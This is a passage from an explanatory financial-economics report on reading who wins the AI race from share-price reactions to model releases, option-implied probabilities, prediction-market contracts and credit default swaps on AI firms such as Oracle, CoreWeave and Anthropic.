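If investors think a new model will take customers from other labs, which economists call business stealing, those labs' shares should fall. If investors instead conclude that AI can do more than they had assumed and that every lab will sell more, which is called market expansion, rivals' shares should rise.

A release usually changes investors' expectations about both each lab's share of the prize and the size of the prize. Suppose labs A and B are each worth $1.5 trillion, and A's new model raises its expected share of the $3 trillion prize from 50 to 53 percent. If the prize stays the same, A gains 6 percent and B loses 6 percent. If the model also convinces investors that the prize is 4 percent larger, A gains about 10 percent and B loses about 2 percent. If the prize grows by about 6.4 percent, B's price doesn't move, even though its expected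 share has fallen by three percentage points.

A new model can change both the total profit investors expect from AI and how they expect rival labs to divide it. If two rival labs had their own share prices, these effects could be separated, because the labs' combined value would reflect the expected total and the ratio of their values would reflect the expected split. But no two leading US labs have share prices of their own.

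Business stealing also doesn't imply a single winner, because those three points could reflect either a higher chance of taking the whole market or a larger share of a divided one.

Shares also move with the whole market, so an event study compares a share's return with the return that its past behaviour would predict:

AR = r − (a + b r(m))

Here r is the share's return, r(m) is the market's return, and AR is the abnormal return; a and b are estimated from an earlier period. If a is zero and b is 1.5, a share that falls 4 percent while the market falls 2 percent has an abnormal return of −1 percent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns around the event. Most reports of how shares reacted to an AI model omit this adjustment.

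### OpenAI's partners and Alphabet's partners

In 2025, investors who doubted OpenAI could not sell its shares, but they could sell shares of companies that depended on it. By early December, a basket of companies with ties to OpenAI had gained 74 percent for the year, compared with 146 percent for a basket tied to Alphabet and 22 percent for the Nasdaq 100, according to *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount* (Vlastelica, 2025). OpenAI's group consisted mainly of Oracle, CoreWeave and the chip designer AMD, but also included Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank. Alphabet's partners included Broadcom, which helps build its chips, and Lumentum, which makes optical parts for its data centres.

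Doubts about OpenAI began in August, when its GPT-5 model had a mixed reception, and grew in November, when Google released Gemini 3 to enthusiastic reviews. Sam Altman responded by declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to spend far more than it earned, a gap that HSBC estimated at about $207 billion up to 2033. If users moved to Gemini, OpenAI would find it harder to pay Oracle for computing power or AMD for chips, so Google's success was also bad news for companies that did not compete with its models.

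The gap between the two baskets looks like business stealing, but the annual figures are a poor measure of it. They include the months when each new OpenAI deal was lifting its partners' shares, and they don't show how much of the gap opened after Gemini 3 appeared. Both baskets also did far better than the index, as they would in a growing market.

The gap had other possible causes. One strategist told Vlastelica that investors had begun to worry about debt and about circular deals, in which suppliers finance their own customers. Those worries could have lowered Oracle's share price even if ChatGPT had kept all its users. Gemini's success also made Google's chips look better, and those chips compete with AMD's and Nvidia's. The groups also overlapped. Broadcom had agreed in October 2025 to build chips with OpenAI, so it stood to gain whichever lab did well.

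The episode shows how quickly opinion about the leader could change. Brian Colello, an analyst at Morningstar, said that only a couple of months earlier investors would have named OpenAI, rather than Alphabet, as the likely dominant model builder. He was still describing a contest with one winner. By the following May, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in private valuations.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

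*The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga, compares share prices around two Chinese releases. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones.

The models differed mainly in price. Developers pay for AI by the token, a fragment of a word. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1-preview model. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. Moonshot charged $15 for K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used many more tokens to reach an answer, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less.

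| Change in price | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
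| OpenAI (futures) | none | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | none | −1.8% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after the DeepSeek and K3 releases, but the companies that lost most were different. Nvidia fell most after DeepSeek's release, since labs would need fewer chips if they could train and run good models as cheaply as DeepSeek said. Meta, which buys huge quantities of chips, rose. K3 offered no comparable saving, and Taboga reads its release as news that one more credible lab was selling models at existing prices. The two listed Chinese companies that do little except develop models fell most after that release.

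The fall in Zhipu's shares is the clearest sign of business stealing in this evidence. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until Moonshot released K3. The same tests cost 3.4 times as much to run on K3, so Moonshot had not undercut Zhipu. Investors seem to have thought that much of Zhipu's value depended on having the best open-weight model, as they would if they expected most customers to choose the leading model.

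A less dramatic explanation is that an extra competitor reduces everyone's profit margins, which would hurt small labs even if several companies shared the market. Moonshot's own price would help to decide between the two explanations. A gain about as large as its rivals' losses would suggest that business had moved from them to Moonshot, while a smaller gain would suggest that competition had destroyed some of the profit. But Moonshot was private. Reports in the following days said it was seeking a Hong Kong listing at about $30 billion, but there was no market price from the week before to compare with that figure.

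Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop strong open-weight models, but none of their shares fell much. Taboga attributes this to assets that a rival's model can't replace, such as cloud services, devices and customer relationships. Another possible explanation is that AI models make up only a small part of each company's value. If they made up 3 percent of Alibaba's value and lost 35 percent of their worth, Alibaba's shares would fall by about 1 percent, slightly more than they did. Its model business could therefore have suffered as badly as Zhipu's with little effect on the share price.

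The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on their eventual listings, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. OpenAI fell by more than the Nasdaq 100 and Anthropic by less, so investors may have thought OpenAI was more exposed to a cheaper rival. Taboga warns that little money trades in these contracts, and a gap of three points is too small to rely on.

Taboga calls all these figures descriptive because he did not adjust them for market movements or other news. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the July one coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. The choice of dates is also a problem, since a window picked because prices moved in it is bound to show a reaction. DeepSeek's release had little effect for several days, and Taboga followed market commentary in starting that window on 24 January.

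The larger effect of cheaper AI turned out to be market growth, not the harm to chip makers that investors expected when they first reacted to R1. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, weekly usage grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The closed models of the four leading US labs handled nearly forty times as many tokens as before, even though their share fell from 64 to 23 percent. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

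K3 also lost its position within days. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 in the rankings.

### Returns around 65 releases

Two events are too few to support a general conclusion. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studies 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it calls frontier providers, and 36 releases by other companies.

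They began with OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover about 2 percent of the world's AI usage. From the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users they built a single index. They then estimated, for each US company and each week,

r(i) = α(i) + β(i) AI + b(i) r(m) + ε(i)

using the previous 13 weeks of returns. AI is the index, r(m) is the market's return and ε(i) is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient β(i) is the company's AI exposure: how much its shares tend to rise in a week when AI use grows unusually fast, after allowing for the market. Finally, they sorted about 3,400 companies into five equal groups by exposure and compared the top group with the bottom one around each release.

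When a frontier provider released a model, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7 percent from the release day to five trading days later. Adjusting for standard risk factors and for momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep rising) reduced the gap to 0.9 percent, which was only weakly significant. Releases by other companies had smaller effects.

The gap reached about 3.5 percent when measured from five days before a frontier release, so roughly half of it opened before the model was public. One explanation is leaks, and another is that investors often know a release is coming. On release day, prices respond only to the part of the news that investors had not expected. If they were already 80 percent sure of a strong model, its arrival would produce a fifth of the full effect. Momentum may also account for some of the early gap, because the most exposed companies had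 gained 14 percent over most of the previous year, compared with 3 percent for the least exposed.

The gap also appeared outside release weeks. Over the whole sample, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 0.60 percent a week, and by 0.34 percent when Borri and colleagues left out weeks with a frontier release. If the 29 releases fell in 29 different weeks, the gap averaged about 1.3 percent in those weeks. But the full set of 65 releases came roughly every eight or nine trading days, so a three-week window around one release will often contain another, which makes the market's response to each hard to isolate.

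Few of the companies in this comparison are competing to build the best model. The most exposed members of the S&P 500 include the advertising software company AppLovin, the travel company Expedia and the power company NRG Energy. The least exposed include Moderna and Estée Lauder. The results suggest that when a strong model appears, investors revise their views of which companies across the economy will gain from AI. That is closer to market expansion than to a contest between labs. However, the gap between the two groups could also widen because shares in the least exposed companies fall, so a wider gap doesn't establish that the total gains grew.

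The design can't detect business stealing between labs, because it treats a release by any of the five frontier providers as the same kind of event. If Google's releases hurt Microsoft and OpenAI's releases hurt Alphabet, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Separating them would mean studying each provider's releases alone, but 29 releases across five providers is only about six each.

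Lumentum, which was in the Alphabet basket in 2025, is among the most exposed companies, while AMD, which was in the OpenAI basket, is among the least. Some of the difference between the baskets may therefore reflect how their members respond to growth in AI generally, rather than Google gaining on OpenAI.

### Anthropic's listing and the days after it

Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading, while many other AI shares fell. The S&P 500 lost 2 percent, Nvidia fell for a sixth day in a row, and CoreWeave, which rents computing power to labs, fell steeply, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026). On its face, this looks like investors moving money from the rest of the industry to one lab.

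Other news could explain the falls. Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026) reported that markets put the chance of a rise in US interest rates in December at 94 percent, that Nvidia was in a leadership crisis, and that AMD was down 9.2 percent at midday after a short seller announced a bet against it. The Straits Times quoted the fund manager Jed Ellerbroek as saying that the money going into Anthropic was "coming from somewhere". Investors who sold Nvidia shares to buy Anthropic's would have pushed Nvidia's price down even if their view of its prospects had not changed.

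SoftBank looks like a better stand-in for OpenAI, since it owns about 13 percent of the company. Its shares fell 14.5 percent on 20 November, days after its founder, Masayoshi Son, admitted he regretted not investing in Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank Loses 14.5% In Worst Day Since 2024* (2026). They fell another 15 percent on 25 November. But Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026) reported that the chip companies Kioxia and Tokyo Electron each fell 14 percent that day and SK Hynix fell 11 percent. None of the three has a comparable stake in OpenAI. SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, whose shares had dropped overnight.

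The timing is also evidence against business stealing. Anthropic's shares had hit their lowest price on 24 November, hours before SoftBank's second fall. If investors had seen the two labs mainly as rivals, bad news for Anthropic should have helped OpenAI's largest outside backers. Suppliers' shares also fell with Anthropic's. *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads* (Moadel, 2026) reported that CoreWeave fell 6 percent and Amazon, an Anthropic investor, fell 2 percent in early trading on 20 November. Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) described Anthropic as a widely used proxy for AI shares. As long as investors use it this way, its price will tend to rise and fall with its rivals', whatever investors expect about the final winner.

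The opposite test is how other companies' shares moved when Anthropic's recovered. On 30 November Anthropic rose 15.9 percent, after gaining 11 percent in the previous session. Nvidia rose 1.4 percent and AMD 0.8 percent, about the same as the Nasdaq index or less, while the storage companies Seagate and Western Digital each rose more than 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The next day Anthropic rose another 4.1 percent, Nvidia 2.7 percent and Alphabet 1.6 percent, while SpaceX fell 0.3 percent and Microsoft 2.4 percent, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *龙头科技股涨跌互现，Anthropic收涨4.05%* (2026).

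Those moves on 1 December fit Pejic's view of a race between Anthropic and Google in which Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, is losing. But Meta, which trains its own models and which Pejic does not consider a serious contender, rose 2.3 percent, more than Alphabet. A one-day fall of 2.4 percent is also not unusual for a technology share. No new model was behind the rise, which Pejic attributes to the cryptography results and index inclusion.

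Alphabet's gain is especially hard to interpret because the company owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in June. Anthropic's rise on 30 November added roughly $190 billion to the value of its outstanding shares, or about $260 billion on a fully diluted basis. A 14 percent stake would have gained between $25 billion and $35 billion. Google's own AI business could have lost that much value to Anthropic without any fall in Alphabet's shares. Amazon and Microsoft have stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so their share prices are hard to interpret for the same reason.

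### One winner, a changing leader or a rising market

How the size of price reactions changes over time may be more informative than any single reaction. Suppose a strong release doubles the odds that lab A will be the sole winner. A 50 percent chance would rise to 67 percent, but a 95 percent chance would rise only to about 97 percent. Releases should therefore affect the labs' relative values less as investors settle on a winner.

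Model releases have not become less important to investors so far. Investors turned from OpenAI to Alphabet in late 2025 and put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI the following spring, and Zhipu lost a third of its value around a single release in July 2026. These shifts fit a changing leader and are strong evidence that investors did not believe the winner was already known. They don't show whether investors expected a single winner, because investors who were certain that one lab would win, but had no idea which, would react at least as strongly to each release.

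Market expansion is just as visible in share prices. Both baskets beat the Nasdaq 100 by a wide margin in 2025, and many of Anthropic's suppliers' shares fell and recovered with it in November. But rivals' shares can move together even if only one company will win the market. The share prices are best described as a rising market in which the leader changes, and the rivalry is clearest among small Chinese labs that have no other business.

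A listing by OpenAI in 2027 would allow a much better test. An analyst could measure how Anthropic's shares move when OpenAI releases a model, and the reverse, without using suppliers or investors as stand-ins. The main obstacle would be the small number of releases. Suppose a rival's strong release lowers Anthropic's shares by 1 percent on average, and other news typically moves them by 4 percent a day relative to the market. The average over N releases then has a standard error of 4/√N percent, so an analyst would need about 64 releases before the effect was twice the standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. At the recent pace of about 13 frontier releases a year, that would take around five years. If share prices already reflected half of each release's effect beforehand, the measured effect would be 0.5 percent, and the analyst would need 256 releases.

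## Options and prediction markets

Options and prediction-market contracts give more direct evidence than share prices about who will win in AI. An option's value depends on extreme outcomes, which is why the option to buy lab A was worth $0.5 trillion when a single winner was certain and nothing when a shared market was certain. A prediction contract pays if a named event happens. Both have a price today, so an analyst doesn't have to wait years for enough model releases to average over.

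### From option prices to probabilities

A call option lets its owner buy a share at a set price, called the strike. Suppose one-year calls on a share cost $14 at a strike of $90, $8 at $100 and $4 at $110, and ignore interest. Someone who buys the $90 and $110 calls and sells two of the $100 calls pays $18 and receives $16, so the position costs $2. If the share ends the year at $100, the $90 call pays $10 and the others pay nothing. The payout shrinks as the final price moves away from $100 and is zero below $90 and above $110.

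A position that costs $2 and pays at most $10 implies a risk-neutral probability of about 20 percent that the share ends near $100. Comparing pairs of calls gives the same result. The $90 call costs $6 more than the $100 call and can pay at most $10 more, which implies a 60 percent chance that the share ends above about $95. The $100 call costs $4 more than the $110 call, which implies a 40 percent chance that it ends above about $105. The difference is the 20 percent chance that it ends between those two prices.

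Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger published the general version in 1978. Hanke, Poulsen and Weissensteiner (2018), in *Event-Related Exchange Rate Forecasts Combining Information from Betting Quotes and Option Prices*, write it in a form equivalent to

φ(K) = e^(rT) ∂²C / ∂K²

where C is the price of a call with strike K, T is the time until it expires, r is the interest rate, and φ(K) is the probability per dollar of share price around K. The second derivative measures how quickly the call's price flattens out as the strike rises. In the example it is $2 divided by the square of the $10 gap, or 2 percent for each dollar near $100.

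The formula needs a price at every possible strike, but exchanges list options at only some. DeSimone and Shrestha, writing for the data company OptionMetrics, fill the gaps in the usual way. They convert each option's price into its implied volatility, the size of yearly price swings at which the standard Black-Scholes formula gives that price. The three calls above fit a $100 share with a volatility of about 20 percent. They then draw a smooth curve through the volatilities, convert the curve back into option prices, and apply the Breeden-Litzenberger formula to those prices.

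The estimate is very sensitive to small price errors. If an out-of-date quote put the $100 call at $7.75 instead of $8, the implied probability would be 25 percent instead of 20. Beyond the highest strike, the method gives only the total probability that the price ends above it.

Investors' fear of losses also distorts the probabilities inferred from option prices. If the Black-Scholes formula were right, options at every strike would have the same implied volatility. Count Bayesie's *What is the Probability Elon Musk will buy Twitter?* (2022) shows that Amazon options had much higher volatilities at extreme strikes, particularly low ones. The higher volatilities at low strikes partly reflect a real chance of a crash, but they also reflect the extra amount investors will pay for protection, so options probably overstate the chance that a lab collapses.

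### Two humps

In a winner-take-all market, the implied distribution should have two humps, one for winning and one for losing. Suppose a lab's share costs $100, and within a year it will be worth $190 if investors learn the lab has won or $10 if they learn it has lost. If winning and losing are equally likely, calls at $90, $100 and $110 cost $50, $45 and $40. The position that cost $2 in the earlier example now costs nothing, because the share cannot end near $100.

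Investors would rarely be so sure that a race would end within a year. If they gave that a 20 percent chance and otherwise expected the share to behave as in the first example, the implied probability of it ending near $100 would fall only from 20 to 16 percent, but the price of a call with a strike of $150 would rise from about 20 cents to more than $4. Evidence of such expectations would therefore appear mainly in the prices of options with strikes far from the current share price.

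Ordinary volatility can also hide the humps. Two equally likely outcomes with the same spread produce two humps only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If other news moves a $100 share by 4 percent on a typical day, the standard deviation over a year is about $63, so the centres would have to be about $127 apart. For a share that will be worth $200 if the lab wins and nothing if it loses, one year's news would have to move the lab's chance of winning from 50 percent to below 18 or above 82 percent to produce two humps. Over a month, the centres need to be only about $37 apart.

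This is why two humps tend to appear in short-dated options just before a scheduled announcement. Alexiou, Goyal and colleagues (2025) find in *Pricing Event Risk* that the humps are frequent before companies report earnings and disappear quickly afterwards. Options on a small drug company awaiting the result of its only trial should show the same shape, since its shares will jump or collapse in a day.

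Takeovers can produce very clear humps in the probability distribution. In December 2025, Paramount Skydance made a hostile bid of $30 a share for Warner Bros. Discovery, which had already agreed to a lower-valued deal with Netflix. DeSimone and Shrestha found one hump near $27.75, the price they expected the shares to fall to if the bid failed, and another near $30.50. They added up the probabilities of all prices above $30 to estimate a 57.3 percent chance of success. A deal completed at exactly the offer price would fall on that cutoff, so the method does not justify reporting the estimate to a decimal place.

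Evidence from votes is more mixed. A month before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, Hanke and colleagues found a small extra hump in the distribution for the pound, corresponding to a large fall. The distribution for the Mexican peso before that year's US presidential election was close to a single bell curve, although the peso lost about 10 percent after Donald Trump won. Research on Quebec's 1995 independence referendum found one to three peaks, depending on the day. Hanke and colleagues attribute this variation to estimating too many quantities from a few option prices.

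They solved that problem by taking the probability of each result from betting odds and using options only to estimate what would happen to the currency. Three months before the referendum, with the pound at $1.41, they estimated that it would fall to $1.33 after a vote to leave. It traded between $1.29 and $1.33 in the days after the vote. Market prices therefore gave a good estimate of the effect of a vote to leave, even though betting odds immediately beforehand implied only a 23 percent chance of one.

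Their method requires an event with a known date, plenty of betting on it, and options at many strikes, but the AI race has no known end date. Earlier studies of undated events, such as the end of Switzerland's limit on the value of the franc, produced unstable estimates because raising an event's probability affects many option prices in the same way as raising its size. For example, a 20 percent chance that a $100 share gains $50 and a 10 percent chance that it gains $100 each add $10 to the value of a $100 call. The two cases differ only at higher strikes, such as $150, where a call would be worth nothing in the first case and $5 in the second.

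### Options on AI companies

Investors can trade options on Alphabet, Nvidia, SpaceX and, since 23 November 2026, Anthropic. *US venues to roll out Anthropic options* (Bulusu, 2026) lists six exchange operators, including Cboe and Nasdaq, that introduced Anthropic options that day. *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that almost 500,000 contracts changed hands by noon the next day, as the shares fell below their offer price. A standard contract covers 100 shares, so those trades covered about 50 million shares.

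Much of this trading concerns the next few days or weeks. *IG unveils ‘world’s first’ daily Anthropic options* (Investment Week, 2026) reported that the broker IG launched what it described as the first daily Anthropic options on 1 December. When SpaceX options began trading in June, the trades came mainly from individual investors, a Cboe executive told Ahmed and Matthews of Reuters. The longest standard options on large US companies expire no more than about three years ahead. An option that expires in 2028 pays according to the share price at that time, which will reflect investors' guesses about the winner but may come long before anyone knows who it is.

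Options on most of these companies are also poor evidence of whether AI will have a single winner. Nvidia sells chips to several labs, so its options mainly reflect the expected size of the gains from AI. Alphabet's options also depend on advertising, and SpaceX's on rockets. Anthropic's options are the most relevant, but at the start of December they had existed for less than two weeks. Nobody appears to have used any of these options to publish an estimate of the chance of a single AI winner.

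Such an estimate would need more than options on one lab, because a general boom or bust in AI could also produce two humps. Suppose shares in labs A and B will each end at either $10 or $190, with equal probability. If the labs are competing for one prize, one share will end at $190 and the other at $10, so the pair will be worth $200. If both labs instead depend on the same boom, the pair will end at either $20 or $380. Options on either lab alone cost the same in both cases, but a call on the pair with a strike of $200 is worth nothing in the first case and $90 in the second.

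Options on a fund that held both labs would therefore be better evidence than options on either one. That test must wait until OpenAI lists its shares. Anthropic and Alphabet are the closest available pair, but Alphabet's large stake in Anthropic would make their shares rise together even if the two were rivals.

### What prediction contracts measure

Many contracts about AI companies on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi concern which company has the best model. Kalshi offered a contract for each company on whether it would have a top-ranked model at some time in 2026. By early March, Google's and Anthropic's had paid out, while OpenAI's stood at 61 cents and xAI's at 54, according to Octagon AI, which publishes prediction market analysis.

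These prices add up to far more than a dollar because several companies can qualify in the same year. Read as probabilities, they sum to the expected number of companies that will qualify. With Google and Anthropic counted as certain and every other company at its last trade, the total is about 4.2, so traders expected roughly four companies to reach the top rank during the year. Like the reversal in the labs' valuations, this is evidence of a changing leader but provides little evidence about how the profits will be divided.

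The contracts respond strongly to relevant news. Anthropic's price rose from 43 to 85 cents on 6 February, the day after the company released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's rose from 58 to 67 cents on 1 March, which Octagon AI attributes mainly to a $110 billion funding round. The second move shows that traders treat funding as a cause of good models, much as Pejic does, but it is little evidence of whether good models lead to profits.

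Many contracts settle on the Arena leaderboard. Accrue's *which company has second best ai model end of december* gives the rules for a set that settled at the end of 2025. If two models tied, the company whose name came first alphabetically took second place. Such rules are reasonable for a bet, but the result can depend on a point or two, or on which lab released a model that month. Some company will lead the leaderboard whether the market is shared or winner-take-all, so a price of 90 cents for one lab is compatible with either.

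Contracts on company size have a similar weakness, because they pay the same whether the largest company is one percent larger than the next or three times as large. In late 2025, Polymarket gave Alphabet and Nvidia a 36 percent chance each of being the world's largest company at the end of 2026, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race* (2025). That comparison bears on whether chip designers or companies with their own models keep more of the profit, but not on the size of the difference. A contract on whether Anthropic or OpenAI will be worth more would have the same limitation.

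A contract's wording can also matter more than investors' opinions. On the morning of Anthropic's debut, Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, linked a sudden fall in the odds of a $1.5 trillion valuation to how the shares were counted. To reach $1.5 trillion, Anthropic needed a price of about $115 on the basic share count but about $84 on the fully diluted count. The first day's close fell between the two, so the valuation reached $1.5 trillion only on the diluted count.

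### Thin trading

Prices for events only a few months away can be based on very little trading. In late July 2026, contracts on having the best model at the end of December stood at 12 cents for Google, 9 cents for OpenAI and 3 cents for xAI, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. Trading totaled about $1,400 in the Google contract and $194 in the OpenAI contract. The DeepSeek contract was priced at 2 cents although nobody had traded it. By contrast, the 18 contracts on second place at the end of 2025 had attracted $2 million by the time they settled, though that is still far less than the £127 million that gamblers staked on the Brexit referendum on Betfair, a betting exchange.

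Thin trading leaves a wide gap between buying and selling prices. In Kalshi's market in early March, a contract that paid $1 if ByteDance reached the top rank cost 22 cents, and one that paid $1 if it didn't cost 85 cents. Buying both would have cost $1.07 for a certain payout of $1. A trader could not have expected to profit from either contract if the true probability was between 15 and 22 percent. The last trade had been at 14 cents, just below that range.

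Low prices are especially unreliable. A trader certain that xAI would not lead in December could have bet against it for 97 cents in July and earned 3 percent over five months, before fees. That is not much more than the interest on a government bond, so few people would bother to push an inflated price down. Adding up many such prices, as in the count of four leading companies, probably overstates the total a little.

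An exchange could easily design a better contract. It could offer one for each lab that paid $1 if the lab earned at least 80 percent of all frontier labs' profits in 2031. At most one could pay, so the sum of their prices, adjusted for interest, would be the risk-neutral probability of a winner-take-all outcome, even if traders disagreed about which lab would win. Settling the contracts would be harder, because OpenAI is private and an arbiter would have to separate the profit on Google's models from that of its advertising and cloud businesses. The contracts would also need traders willing to tie up money for five years, and a five-month contract on OpenAI had attracted less than $200.

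## Corporate bond spreads and credit default swaps

Prediction contracts on AI companies attract little money, but investors have lent hundreds of billions of dollars to the companies that build and house AI systems, and much of that debt has a daily price. A lender's gains are capped. If Oracle, which rents computing power to AI labs, borrows $1 billion for five years and its cloud business then triples, the bondholders get only interest and their $1 billion back. If Oracle can't pay, they lose much of that $1 billion. Credit prices therefore contain a lot of information about which companies might fail but very little about how much a winner might earn.

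The usual measure is the credit spread, the extra yield that a company's bond pays over a government bond of the same maturity. Investors quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

### Risky debt as safe debt minus an option

The economist Robert Merton explained in 1974 why lenders require a spread. Suppose a company owes D on a single date, when its assets will be worth V. If V is larger than D, the lenders receive D and the shareholders keep the rest. Otherwise the lenders take the assets. The lenders' payoff is

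min(V, D) = D − max(D − V, 0)

The first term is a risk-free loan. The second is the payoff of a put option, the right to sell something at a price agreed in advance. Shareholders can, in effect, sell the company to its lenders for D when it is worth less than that, and they pay for this right through the credit spread. In the example of labs A and B, where A owed $0.5 trillion, the put was worth nothing if the labs shared the market and $0.25 trillion if one lab took everything.

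Like any option, the put is worth more when the range of possible outcomes is wider. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 billion and owes $60 billion due in five years, and government bonds yield 4 percent. If the company's assets have a volatility of 30 percent a year, Merton's formula gives a spread of 142 basis points. At 40 percent volatility and the same asset value, the spread is 316 basis points.

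The spread would also rise to about 316 if volatility stayed at 30 percent and the assets fell in value to about $70 billion. The share price helps to distinguish the two explanations. Higher volatility alone would raise the value of the shares from $54 billion to $58 billion, since lenders bear part of the extra risk, while the fall in assets would cut it to $28 billion. Oracle's case looks more like a fall in assets. By early February 2026 its shares had lost more than half their value since September, according to Fortune (2026), while the cost of insuring its debt had multiplied. Lenders seem to have expected lower profits from Oracle, not just a wider range of outcomes around the same average.

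### From a spread to a default probability

Investors can also buy insurance on a bond through a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The market for swaps on single borrowers is worth about $9 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026).

Suppose a five-year swap costs 150 basis points, or $1.50 a year for every $100 of bonds, and that bondholders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default. The seller would then lose $60. The fee matches the expected loss if the chance of default is 1.50 / 60, or 2.5 percent a year. In general,

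h = s / (1 − R) and Q = 1 − e^(−hT)

where s is the swap's price, R is the share of the money that bondholders recover, h is the yearly default rate, and Q is the probability of default within T years. At 2.5 percent a year, Q is about 12 percent over five years.

The default probability implied by a credit default swap's price depends on the recovery rate, which nobody knows in advance. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports that Oracle's swaps reached a record 385 basis points on 4 December 2026. That implies a 27 percent chance of default within five years if recovery is 40 percent, 21 percent if recovery is 20 percent, and 38 percent if recovery is 60 percent.

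These are all risk-neutral probabilities, which probably overstate the real chance of default, because a company as large as Oracle would probably default when investors were already losing money elsewhere. If a dollar were worth twice as much to them at such a time, the 27 percent would correspond to a real probability of about 16 percent. None of the companies whose swaps rose in autumn 2026 had defaulted or signalled that it might.

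### Prices of AI borrowers in 2025 and 2026

Credit investors watch Oracle more closely than any other borrower. In September 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over five years, and it has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. The table shows how the price of insuring several companies' debt changed, along with default probabilities calculated assuming a 40 percent recovery rate.

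| Borrower | Date | Five-year swap (basis points) | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Lowest point of 2025 | 33 | 3% |
| Oracle | 11 December 2025 | 141 | 11% |
| Oracle | 17 July 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| Oracle | Mid-October 2026 | 288 | 21% |
| Oracle | 4 December 2026 | 385 | 27% |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | 360 | 26% |
| CoreWeave | Mid-October 2026 | Over 1,000 | Over 56% |
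| SoftBank | Mid-October 2026 | 424 | 30% |
| Intel | 30 October 2026 | 128 | 10% |
| Amazon | 30 October 2026 | 94 | 8% |

Connect CRE reported the 2025 lows for Oracle and CoreWeave, and Treasury & Risk (2025) reported the December figure, which was the highest since 2009. 赵 reported in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* that the July record came a week after S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* gives the mid-October prices and adds that CoreWeave owed nearly $50 billion and that its bonds due in 2032 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar.

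Credit default swap spreads for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached records in mid-October, at much lower levels than Oracle's. On 30 October, after disappointing results from Intel and Amazon, spreads for Intel, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, SpaceX and Broadcom set records, according to Sina Finance's *对AI融资潮的恐慌再创新高 英特尔、亚马逊等债券违约保护成本* (2026).

Spreads on the largest companies' bonds rose less. Murugaboopathy (2026) reported in July that the median spread on new five- to seven-year bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was 60 basis points, up from 50 in 2025. For bonds longer than 20 years, it was 118, up from 108.5.

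Meta did some of its borrowing through a joint venture with funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl. In October 2025 the venture sold about $27 billion of bonds to build Hyperion, a Louisiana data centre that Meta will rent. The bonds paid about 225 basis points over Treasuries, roughly twice the spread on the longest bonds that Meta sold in its own name that month. Meta had promised to cover part of the loss if it gave up the lease and the building was worth too little, so investors in both sets of bonds relied mainly on Meta for repayment. The higher spread compensated the venture's investors for a less direct promise and a more complicated bond, and had little to do with whether Meta's models would succeed.

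### What the labs themselves owe

Debt issued by the labs would be better evidence about the winner than debt issued by their suppliers. Suppose that if one of two labs takes the whole market within five years, the other always defaults in that time. Then the chance of a single winner can't exceed the sum of the two labs' five-year default probabilities. If swaps implied a 20 percent chance of default for each lab, the chance of a single winner would be at most 40 percent. But OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money by selling shares, so there is less debt to price.

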